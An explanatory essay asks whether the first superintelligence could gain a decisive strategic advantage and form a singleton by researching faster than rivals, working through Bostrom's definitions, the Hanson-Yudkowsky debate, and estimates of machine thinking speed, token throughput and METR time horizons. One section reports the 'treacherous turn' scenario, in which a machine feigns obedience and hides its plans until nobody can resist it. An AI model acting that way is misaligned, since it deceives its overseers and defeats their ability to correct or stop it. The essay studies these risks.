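# Could the first superintelligence become a singleton by doing research faster than its rivals?

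## What is the argument that the first superintelligence could take control by working faster?

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that the first machine to far surpass human intelligence, or the organisation that owns it, could gain control of the world by doing research faster than anyone else. A machine that thinks thousands of times faster than a person could work through decades of science in days or hours. If that work produced better AI, weapons or defences, the first developer might be too powerful to challenge by the time a second developer had built a comparable machine.

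Most of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program that beats the world champion does not qualify, because it can only play chess.

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, borrowed the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with one member, to describe a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. This standard is demanding enough that a world government would fail it if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth, and a company that merely had a monopoly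 on AI would fall far short. A singleton need not be a tyranny or even a uniform society. Bostrom allows for one that contains many independent groups with conflicting aims, as a liberal democracy does, and for one that its inhabitants would hardly notice.

The argument connects faster research to a singleton through an intermediate step, the decisive strategic advantage. In *Superintelligence 7*, members of Katja Grace's online reading group (2014) quote the definition from Bostrom's book: "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". A project with this advantage could use it to form a singleton, but Bostrom treats having the advantage as separate from being willing to use it. A later essay, *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, includes both in its definition, requiring the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from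 developing stronger technology. The essay gives the example of a bioweapon that kills 99% of humanity and spares a chosen few, which might count as an advantage for a terrorist group but not for a democracy, which could never use it. Bostrom's narrower sense is more useful here because finding out what a leader could do takes different evidence from finding out what it would do.

Working faster is only one way to arrive at a singleton. Bostrom's other examples include a democratic world republic and a world in which all advanced cultures come to share the same basic values, in which case he counts the cultures together as a single agency. A moral code that tells people to favour others who follow it could also produce a singleton, because once enough people comply and can catch cheats, the holdouts do better by joining. Bostrom thinks life originating on Earth will more likely than not form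 a singleton eventually. His reasons include the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and the chance that a catastrophe will persuade people they need a singleton, much as the world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. Neither reason depends on anyone thinking quickly, so a reader can accept his forecast and still reject the argument about speed.

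### Fast, numerous or clever

The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 5* summarise the three forms of superintelligence described in Bostrom's book. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. Adding members or organising them better improves it, and it does best on tasks that can be split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot in practice do at all, much as people can do things no other animal can.

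The argument uses the first form, speed, and usually the second, collective superintelligence, because a developer who has one machine researcher can copy it. It doesn't strictly need the third, quality, because machines no cleverer than good human scientists would be enough if they got through sufficient work before anyone else did. But Bostrom also holds that each form could in time build the others, so all three have the same "indirect reach" even though they differ in "direct reach", the tasks each does well by itself. A machine that was at first only fast might therefore design a qualitatively smarter successor.

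The argument depends on the difference between working faster and having more workers. One researcher who works 1,000 times faster than a person does as much labour in a calendar year as 1,000 researchers working at the ordinary pace. Suppose both the fast researcher and the group have to solve a chain of twenty problems, each of which takes one person a year and requires the answer to the one before. The fast researcher finishes in about a week, while the group may need nearly twenty years because most of its members have to wait. If there were instead 1,000 independent problems of the same size, both would finish in a year.

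The reading-group notes make the same point with the example of a person who runs at ten times normal speed. That person would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. The notes add that groups have to spend time and effort communicating, and that companies and governments are often slow compared with the people inside them. A single mind of comparable total capacity should do at least as well as a crowd at any task, except perhaps where the crowd benefits from its varied knowledge and approaches. According to the notes, even that exception is doubtful, because a fast mind could try different approaches one after another.

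Neither speed nor headcount measures progress, though, since a thousand years of work on a problem could produce nothing. The claim that a machine could do decades of research in hours is about *subjective research time*, the time the work would take a thinker at human speed. To do twenty years of such work in ten hours, a single thinker would have to run more than 17,000 times faster than a person. Whether the results would resemble what human science achieves in twenty years is a separate question, which much of the writing on the subject barely addresses.

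### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Machines will do research far faster than people, because each one thinks faster, because very many work at once, or both.
2. The extra labour will yield real advances, and will not simply pile up against harder problems, slow experiments or a shortage of computers.
3. Those advances will extend beyond AI itself to technologies that confer power over other actors.
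4. When those technologies are ready, the second mover will still be too far behind to answer them.
5. The leader will be able to turn the gap into lasting control, and will choose to.

The sections that follow test these premises in turn.

All five premises have to hold for this route to end in a singleton, which is a reason to be cautious about confident conclusions. For illustration, someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it held, would give the whole argument about 33%. But the premises also support one another. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and AI-driven research advances a hundred times faster than science does today. Those three months then contain twenty-five years of progress at the present pace. A second mover advancing at the same speed might never be more than three months behind, yet at any given date it would face a rival with technology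 a generation ahead. If the first and second premises hold strongly enough, the fourth requires only a small lead in calendar time.

Bostrom (2009) supports the second premise in a short essay, also titled *Superintelligence*. He observes that every invention and theory has passed through a human mind, and suggests that human brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. If he is right, removing that limit would speed up almost everything. The history he points to cannot settle whether brain power is the main limit, because nobody has yet relieved the shortage of minds on a large scale to see what would limit progress next.

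*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects statements from people who accept the later steps. On this view, once AI systems do most AI research themselves, progress compounds, and any gap between the leader and the rest can only widen. The leader then uses the same research capacity to develop military technology. The possible results the paper lists include new weapons of mass destruction, missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence, cyberattacks that disable an opponent's ability to retaliate, and coordinated swarms of drones. Few of the quoted statements include a worked estimate of how long any of these would take to develop.

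### A developer in control, or a machine acting for itself

"The first superintelligence takes control" could mean two things. In one case, a company or government builds the machine, keeps command of it, and uses it against its rivals. In the other, the machine pursues its own goals, and its builders are among the losers. Amadori and colleagues call belief in the first outcome the *dominance doctrine* and belief in the second the *extinction doctrine*. Both camps expect AI to develop at about the same pace, but they disagree about whether anyone will know how to keep a superintelligence under control.

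The argument depends on whether the first mover is a developer or a machine acting for itself. For a developer, the second mover is another laboratory or state, and the lead is the time between the two reaching the same capability. The developer also needs a premise missing from the list above, that its machines will keep doing what it wants while they become far more capable than the people supervising them. A machine acting for itself doesn't need that premise, but it starts in a weaker position. It owns nothing, it runs on other people's computers, and its developer may switch it off. It must therefore become strong enough to resist before anyone detects its plans. Bostrom's book describes how a machine that did not yet have a decisive strategic advantage might behave as its sponsor wished and conceal its plans until nobody could resist. He calls the moment when it drops the pretence a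 "treacherous turn".

A mixed case may be as likely as either. A developer that rushes to exploit a short lead has less time to check whether its machines are trustworthy, so it could outpace its rivals and then lose control to its own system.

### Where the idea came from

Nearly everyone in this debate goes back to a passage by the British statistician I. J. Good. His 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion". Once people had built the first one, they would never have to invent anything again, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them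 how to control it. Good was hopeful about the prospect, and his abstract opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

Good's passage compares machines with people and doesn't mention a rival machine a few months behind. It therefore gives no reason to expect one winner, since every laboratory might go through the explosion together. Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* brought the passage to new readers in the 1990s, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, turned it into a more specific claim about a single project. According to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, his warnings date from as early as 2001, and he thought an AI might improve itself from modest beginnings to superintelligence in days or even hours.

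He defended the claim against the economist Robin Hanson in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008, later published as the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for the sudden take-off. Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which makes tools that help to make better tools. UberTool keeps its improvements to itself and repeats this cycle in private until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working.

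The closest real case Hanson could find was Douglas Engelbart's team, which set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better computer tools. They built the mouse and a working hypertext system, and their 1968 demonstration astonished an audience of computer professionals. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson thought most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that these accumulate across a large community of builders and users. In his view, no single team could generate them all in isolation, even if, like Engelbart's, it had missed no vital idea.

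This picture of progress differs from the one in the five premises, and Hanson supported it with history. The first form of life seems to have eliminated every competitor, but the gains from farming and industry were spread much more evenly. He thought this was mainly because gains leaked to competitors, who increasingly shared standards and could see and copy one another's methods. Competitors also bought from one another, so a winner's suppliers gained too. If AI follows the same course, the whole economy speeds up and the leader remains part of it. Hanson has kept to that view. In a more recent statement, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes and disputes, he foresees a transition lasting roughly a decade, after which the world economy might double every few months instead of every fifteen years.

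Yudkowsky thought the right precedent was the first molecule that copied itself, rather than farming or industry. That molecule changed the planet, despite being a negligible share of its matter, because it carried out a kind of search that nothing else was doing. He argued that an AI that rewrites its own methods of thought would be a comparable break. Engelbart's tools improved what his staff could do but didn't change their brains, so each round of improvement still went at a human pace. Hanson objected that a few weeks was an absurdly short time to go from weak to dominant. Yudkowsky answered that a week sounds short only to a person, and that a fast processor performs about 10^15 steps in that time.

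Hanson wrote that he gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly, and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and that Yudkowsky seemed to give more than 10%. Even Yudkowsky, then, may have thought the event unlikely, though with enormous stakes. They met again in a live debate in June 2011 on whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions did. *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* records that Hanson still found it quite unlikely afterwards that one team's discovery about the design of minds could take that team from tiny to world-conquering in weeks.

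Engelbart's case is a good warning against hype, but it is weaker evidence about machines that do research themselves, because his machines never did. Yudkowsky's replicator shows that an enormous break with the past can happen once, but it doesn't help us tell whether AI is another. Hanson expected software copies of human brains to arrive first and Yudkowsky expected hand-written programs, but developers built large language models instead. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* argues that because these models need long training runs on expensive hardware, a take-off based on them would probably last months or years, and several projects might be taking off at once. That supports Hanson's side on the fourth premise, though it leaves open how much a leader could do with a few months.

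Bostrom's 2014 book gave the argument its present form, with a chapter on the kinds of superintelligence and another on decisive strategic advantage. Ten years later, Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* brought it to a policy audience in Washington, claiming that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Companies have used it too, though they have a motive to do so when seeking investment. Amadori and colleagues cite an investor presentation in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

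After Hanson, the sceptical case was taken up by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects gradual change, though *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gives a fast take-off about a one-in-three chance. One estimate discussed in Grace's reading group was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano pointed out that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output. He saw one realistic exception. If the ability to do AI research went very suddenly from a small part of the economy to nearly all that mattered, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might suddenly have 90%. A slow change of the same size would give everyone else time to adjust. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive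 strategic advantage, especially if they took the world by surprise. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies.

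## How much faster than a person could a machine researcher think?

The largest estimates come from comparing neurons with processors. The fastest neurons can fire up to about a thousand times a second, while an ordinary processor goes through a billion or more clock cycles a second, so by this measure the computer is about a million times faster. Comparing signal speeds gives a similar answer, because the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres a second and wires carry them at more than half the speed of light.

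In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) reached the same figure from physical limits. Each operation at a synapse, the junction between two neurons, uses more than a million times the minimum energy that thermodynamics sets for an irreversible step of computation at room temperature. He concluded that a brain could in principle compute a million times as fast as ours without being smaller or colder. A human mind at that speed would live through a subjective year every 31 seconds. The argument does not show when, or whether, anyone could build such a brain.

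Bostrom's example is a whole brain emulation, a detailed software copy of a human brain. In a passage from *Superintelligence* quoted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), he writes that an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed would read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it would do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. Bostrom is illustrating what these speeds would mean, and he doesn't derive them in the passage.

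The neuroscientist and philosopher Sam Harris (2016), in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, asked a TED audience to imagine a machine no smarter than an average team of researchers at Stanford or MIT. He said that electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so the machine should think about a million times faster than the people who built it. Each week it would do 20,000 years of human-level intellectual work. Harris concluded that being six months ahead of a rival would mean being 500,000 years ahead, "at a minimum". His arithmetic is right, but he assumes that thinking speeds up in proportion to circuit speed. He also treats years of thinking as years of advantage.

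### What "decades in hours" requires

The usual claim is much weaker than Harris's. Suppose a machine has to do thirty years of research in ten hours. Thirty years contain about 263,000 hours, so a single machine researcher would need a *serial speed* of about 26,000, meaning that it completes sequential steps 26,000 times as fast as a person. This counts the hours when a human researcher is asleep or on holiday. If a person works 2,000 hours a year, thirty years of research take 60,000 hours, and a machine that works without breaks needs a serial speed of only 6,000. Versions of the claim that give the machine more time require much lower speeds.

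| Work by one machine researcher | Speed needed, counting every hour of the year | Speed needed, counting 2,000 working hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years in 10 hours | 26,000 | 6,000 |
| 10 years in a day | 3,700 | 830 |
| 10 years in a week | 520 | 120 |
| 10 years in a month | 120 | 27 |

Bostrom and Harris both count every hour, including those when a person wouldn't be working. With a working year of 2,000 hours, Harris's machine would do about 84,000 years' work a week. If the million-fold estimate were sound, the machine could easily do thirty years' work in ten hours.

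### Why a clock rate is not a speed of thought

How much faster a machine could think depends on how many clock cycles a thought takes, as well as on the speed of its circuits. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* suggests that a thought might take about a thousand cycles in a machine that copies the brain's architecture in electronic circuits. At billions of cycles a second, that gives a million-fold speed-up. But if those thousand cycles do the work of one firing of a neuron, and the neuron fires 100 times a second, a processor running at a billion cycles a second is only 10,000 times faster.

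The answer also depends on the choice of neuron. AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence for forecasts about AI, estimates that an average human neuron fires only 0.1 to 2 times a second. At one firing a second, the ratio of clock rate to firing rate is a billion, far above anything that Yudkowsky, Bostrom or Harris claimed. This ratio isn't a measure of the speed of thought, since it can be 10,000 or a billion for the same processor.

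Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, examined the delays inside a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI models. Nvidia's A100 can run at 1.41 billion cycles a second, but it does almost nothing useful in one cycle. Reading from the nearest memory takes about 30 cycles, and from the next nearest, 200 to 350. A neural network's work consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers. With all the delays included, the chip needs at least 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 cycles, for any matrix multiplication, and about 100 microseconds for one that makes good use of its circuits. A large language model does around 200 of these multiplications in sequence for each small piece of text it writes. At 100 microseconds each, they take 20 milliseconds, or about 28 million cycles.

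The brain works slowly but does an enormous amount in parallel. Erdil puts its capacity at about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, about the same as Nvidia's H100 chip, but the brain uses 20 watts and the H100 uses 700. On those figures, a machine with the capacity of one brain, sped up a million times at the H100's efficiency, would draw 700 megawatts, roughly the output of a large power station.

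People who defend the large factors can answer part of this objection by pointing out that the minimum time depends on the longest chain of steps that must be done in order. Someone with enough hardware could do most of the total arithmetic at once. A person can react to an event in about 300 milliseconds, which is enough time for at most a few hundred neural firings in sequence. Electronic circuits could run that many steps in sequence very quickly.

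An engineer who works on chips for running AI models described a design like this in a reply to *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. It gives each of a model's 175 billion connections its own multiplier. The engineer estimated that such a machine could run one to two million times faster than the brain using 2024 manufacturing methods, but would need about 310,000 times as many multipliers as an H100 contains. Erdil objected that signals take time to cross a machine that size. A single chip with 10^15 multipliers would cover about two square kilometres, and the speed of light would limit its clock to around 300,000 cycles a second. The engineer answered that designers would use thousands of smaller chips with optical links between them, but accepted that nobody would build the machine for commercial reasons, since slower systems that share their hardware earn much more from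 the same silicon.

A very large speedup over human thought may be physically possible, but the first superintelligence will probably run on hardware its developer already has, which for now means chips bought to train and run language models.

### How fast language models write

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a short word or part of a longer one, and three English words come to about four tokens. The model passes the text so far through its layers and calculates how likely each possible next token is. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In the basic scheme, each pass has to wait for the one before it, so the time per pass sets the speed of a single stream of text. Some systems instead guess several tokens ahead and check them together. At Erdil's figure of 20 milliseconds a pass, the basic scheme produces 50 tokens a second.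 The same chips can generate text for many other users during those 20 milliseconds, which multiplies the total output but doesn't speed up any one stream.

*Inference economics of language models* (2025) gives a mathematical model of what limits the speed at which a language model can generate text: how fast chips do arithmetic, read from memory and pass data to one another, plus the fixed delays in these steps. Memory speed is often the tightest limit on generating text for one user. For each new token, the hardware has to read the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. If the weights fill 140 gigabytes and a chip reads 3.5 terabytes a second, each reading takes 40 milliseconds, so the chip can generate at most 25 tokens a second for one user.

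However, once the chip has read a set of weights, it can apply them to many users' texts before reading the next set. Providers therefore group requests into batches, which spreads the cost of each reading across many users. But a larger batch requires more arithmetic and more reading of stored text at each step, so every user in it waits longer for the next token. Serving fewer users at once makes each user's text appear faster but makes each token more expensive.

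A developer who wants more speed than that can divide the work among more chips. Halving a matrix multiplication along each of its three dimensions splits it among eight chips. Each chip does an eighth of the arithmetic but still has to read a quarter of the data, so the step takes a quarter of the time if reading is the constraint.

*Inference economics of language models* predicts that a model's serial speed will quadruple each time its developer accepts half as much output from each chip. At that rate, a machine researcher that ran at five times human speed on fully used chips could run at 125 times human speed if its owner gave up four-fifths of the total output.

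The fixed delays eventually limit this. At Erdil's minimum of 4.5 microseconds each, 200 multiplications in a row take 0.9 milliseconds, so a single stream on an A100 could not go much beyond 1,100 tokens a second at any price. Specialised hardware is faster. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* gives a 2025 figure of 1,500 tokens a second for a version of Meta's Llama model with 70 billion weights, running on Cerebras chips. The leading systems are much larger and would run more slowly on the same chips.

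The essay argues that 1,500 tokens a second is far below the limit, and guesses that a task which took that system 1,500 milliseconds could take about 10. Its suggestions include shortening the reasoning a model writes out before answering, wiring the weights permanently into a chip, and using heavy cooling to run the chip faster. Together these would give a 150-fold speedup. But part of the speedup comes from cutting the model down so that it needs fewer operations, and that may make it a worse researcher.

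### From words to thoughts

People speak about two words a second and read about four, and a quick typist types about one. The Cerebras system writes 1,500 tokens a second, or about 1,100 words. That is around 1,100 times faster than a quick typist types, 500 times faster than people talk and 270 times faster than they read.

These ratios are a poor guide to how fast the system thinks. A researcher may spend a day on a page that takes ten minutes to type, so a model that wrote an equally good page in a second would be much more than 1,100 times faster. But a model may also write thousands of tokens of reasoning to reach a conclusion that a specialist sees at a glance, or try an approach that fails and have to start again. Smaller models write faster than larger ones, but their work is generally worse.

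Erdil offered chess as a counterexample to the claim that computers have always been far faster than people at whatever they have learned to do. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue played at about the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it needed a supercomputer. Programs on ordinary computers could match top players only if given vastly more time. The first machine to do research as well as a good scientist might likewise be slow, and become fast only later.

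Timing whole tasks avoids some of these problems. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), part of the AI 2027 scenario, defines a "superhuman coder" that completes coding tasks 30 times as fast as a company's best programmer, however quickly it writes or "thinks". This measure includes time lost to false starts as well as time spent writing. But it applies only to the tasks someone has timed, and a project that includes experiments must still wait for their results.

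By a rough conversion, the hardware is far too slow for "decades in hours". Suppose a person's thinking is equivalent to ten tokens a second, about three times the rate of speech. The Cerebras system would then run at 150 times human speed. A factor of 26,000 would take 260,000 tokens a second, or about four microseconds per token. An A100 can't finish even one matrix multiplication in that time, and each token needs about 200. The easier factor of 6,000 allows 17 microseconds per token, enough for three multiplications. Developers would need very different hardware, or models that take far fewer steps or get much more done with each token.

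Even people who expect AI to accelerate its own development often use factors well below these. Tom Davidson, who builds mathematical models of that process, starts with AI systems that match top human experts and think 30 times faster than people. He stipulates the 30 as a starting point, and nobody has measured it. He then uses an estimate that he credits to Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. Greenblatt thinks a million-fold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in software) might provide 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times faster and significantly more capable. On that basis, 30,000 AIs at 30 times human speed would become 30 million at 120 times.

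At 120 times human speed, one of these AIs would need three months to do thirty years of thinking, or three weeks if a year means 2,000 working hours. That is about 220 times slower than the ten-hour claim in calendar time, or 50 times slower in working hours. The developer could try running fewer copies at higher speed. If serial speed kept quadrupling with each halving of output, going from 120 to 26,000 times human speed would mean giving up about 93% of total output, which a developer in a race might well accept. On chips like the A100, fixed delays would prevent further speedup long before that point.

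In Greenblatt's estimate, most of the extra labour comes from the thousand-fold rise in numbers. Thirty million AIs could together do far more than thirty years of work in ten hours, but none would have spent more than about seven working months on its problem.

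## How many years of human research could a developer's machines do, and how is that counted?

A developer might be able to run millions of machine researchers at once, even if it cannot make one think thousands of times faster than a person. Writers on the subject usually count the combined work in *researcher-year equivalents*. They estimate how much machine work equals one human researcher's working year, then use that unit to total the work of all the copies.

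The totals are huge, and they can differ a hundredfold depending on the method. One method compares the amount of text a machine generates with the amount a person thinks through in a day. Another measures how long people take to do tasks that the machine can do. A third starts from the machine's finished results and estimates how long people would have needed to produce them.

### Dividing tokens by working days

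The token method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025). Denain, Ho and Sevilla estimated how many tokens OpenAI's chips could generate in a day and divided by the number needed to do one person's daily work.

For the first number, they estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100 chips for running its models. They put the useful output at about 10^25 arithmetic operations a day, allowing for the fact that chips rarely run near full capacity. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. Usage figures gave a similar result. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day, which at 4,000 tokens each is 16 trillion tokens, and adding a quarter for outside developers brings the total to 20 trillion. The final estimate was 19 trillion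 tokens a day.

The second number is much harder to estimate. If people think at 380 words a minute, they use about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, and OpenAI could run about 80 million digital workers. But a GPT-5 token may not accomplish as much as a token of human thought. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens. Eight hours of such work would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two approaches and got a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. This estimate covers only tasks that AI systems can already do.

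The same chips yield different counts depending on how a worker is defined. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by the estimated capacity of a human brain, 10^15 operations a second, gives only about 100,000 workers. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a blogger's estimate, allots each worker 57.6 million tokens a month, the output of a model writing 100 tokens a second for 160 hours. It estimates that the whole world's computing power could support 6.8 million AI workers, about as many as Epoch AI estimated for one company.

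Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, applied the token method to research. Their paper has more than twenty authors, including staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They start from 10^13 tokens a day for OpenAI alone, which is probably low for 2026, since it is no higher than Epoch AI's estimate of a year earlier. For the size of a researcher's day, they use RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which models wrote 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours. The division is then

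10^13 tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7 researchers.

Allowing for a factor of ten either way, the estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million. The leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers.

At the low end, the machines would do two million researcher-days of work every day. At 250 working days a year, that is 8,000 researcher-years a day, or about 330 an hour.

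| Machine workforce | Researcher-years per day | Researcher-years per hour | Time to do 30 researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million (high estimate) | 800,000 | 33,000 | 3 seconds |
| 20 million (central estimate) | 80,000 | 3,300 | 32 seconds |
| 2 million (low estimate) | 8,000 | 330 | 5 minutes |
| 20,000 (low estimate, running costs 100 times higher) | 80 | 3.3 | 9 hours |

"Decades of research in hours" is easy to reach if it refers to the total amount of labour. Chan and colleagues assume that machines as good at AI research as human experts will cost about as much to run as today's models. But even if the machines cost a hundred times as much, they could still do 30 researcher-years in a working day on the lowest estimate, as the last row of the table shows. High costs might not last long either, since Chan and colleagues cite a finding that the price of running a model at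 a given level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, partly because of better hardware. The developer would have to stop serving customers to use all its capacity for research, but one per cent of the central estimate would still be 33 researcher-years an hour.

### What a token-based researcher-day buys

The 500,000-token figure is the weak point because it measures how much the models wrote during a run, regardless of whether the result was as good as an expert's day of work. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) observe in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* that models tend to progress faster than people at first on RE-Bench, but people later overtake them. A run may therefore use a researcher-day's worth of tokens without achieving what a researcher would in a day.

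Spending at OpenAI provides a rough check. According to ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*, the company's researchers now each use around $600 worth of tokens a day, and a few use more than ten times that. At $10 per million tokens, the price Epoch AI used for GPT-5's output, $600 buys 60 million tokens. At the RE-Bench rate, that is 120 researcher-days of labour per researcher per day. The true number is lower, because some of the money pays for text that the models read, and newer models may cost more. But even a tenth of that number would add the labour of twelve people for each researcher. The effect of a thirteenfold increase in research labour would be hard to miss, so most of these tokens probably provide much less labour than the RE-Bench rate implies.

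The total also doesn't show how little work each copy does, which matters when the steps of a problem have to be done in order. Suppose each copy writes 50 tokens a second, an ordinary speed for a large model on an A100 chip. In ten hours it would write 1.8 million tokens, or 3.6 researcher-days of work at the RE-Bench rate. The central workforce would do 33,000 researcher-years of work in those ten hours, but no copy would have done a full working week. At 1,500 tokens a second, the speed of the Cerebras system, each copy would do about five months of work.

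People already use machine labour in this form on a small scale. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* describes how the company's staff use Codex, a system that writes and runs code. By June 2026 the top 1% of daily users were regularly getting more than 60 hours of agent work in a day. That figure is a total across separate jobs, so each of these users must have had at least three agents working at once at some point in the day.

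### How long a task can a machine finish?

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, instead measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model has a given chance of success. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how time horizons are measured. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives each model the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon, defined the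 same way, is shorter because models do better on short tasks.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, though it is often mistaken for the length of time a machine can work by itself. METR finds that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model might need only half an hour for a task that takes a person two hours. The horizon also doesn't measure the size of a developer's workforce, since a million copies of a model with a two-hour horizon still have a two-hour horizon.

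A model's time horizon gives some idea of how large a piece of research a developer could hand to one machine. Suppose a project has twenty stages and will fail if any stage fails. A machine with an 80% chance at each stage would complete the project about 1% of the time, and one with a 50% chance would complete it about once in a million attempts. Real projects fail less easily, since researchers can often test a stage and repeat it, but repetition doesn't always help. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR examined its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks and failed all six attempts at another third. More copies would help with the tasks in between, but failing every attempt suggests that a model lacks something the task requires.

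METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because many people could work on them at the same time. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. A total of 8,000 researcher-years could consist entirely of short, separate tasks.

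METR's test can no longer reliably measure the leading models. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The test therefore cannot show whether a machine could carry out a research project that takes a person a month. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, extended the trend and projected a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Chan and colleagues extend the faster trend since 2024 and get several months by mid-2028. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR employee says they think horizons on some very precisely specified software tasks already exceed a hundred hours.

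Longer tests may not settle the matter. A participant in the online discussion *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* complained that a supposed 16-hour task is basically two 8-hour tasks put together. According to the same discussion, most work that takes people more than 16 hours is hard to turn into a test because it isn't self-contained, and many measures that might replace the time horizon would not use human hours.

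Even below the ceiling, METR's scale measures hours worked by people new to the task, like a contractor on the first day of a job. *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks*, by tuesdaybornwhale, reports that when METR tried some of its internal software problems on outside contractors, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who normally maintained the code. A task that takes a newcomer 16 hours might take an insider one to three. The estimated horizon also depends on the choice of curve. For recent models, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) finds that other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

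*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that the measure is unfair to machines because it holds them to a fixed success rate of 50% or 80%, a standard that people don't meet because they too fail more often as tasks get longer. METR has given less weight to its data on human failures because the people it hired had little incentive to finish the long tasks. The paper's objection is reasonable when comparing a machine with a typical contractor, but a laboratory that wants to leave a project entirely to machines needs to know how often they will fail, however often people do.

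### Six months in a day

The best-known claims about compressed research time are about Kosmos, a system sold by Edison Scientific. A user gives it a dataset and a research question, and it works for up to 12 hours. It runs many copies of one program that analyses data and another that reads scientific papers, keeps a shared record of what they find, and then writes a report. Edison claims that one run does the equivalent of six months of a scientist's research.

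The figure comes from estimates by seven scientists. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Kosmos* that the company worked with academic groups, ran the system on their questions and then asked how long they would have needed to reach the same findings. The answers averaged 6.14 months, with a standard deviation of about two and a half months. Nobody timed a scientist doing the same work, and academic collaborators are also among the paper's authors. In the company's announcement, also called *Kosmos*, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) concede that human estimates of time saved are "intrinsically suspect" and say they were sceptical when they first saw the result.

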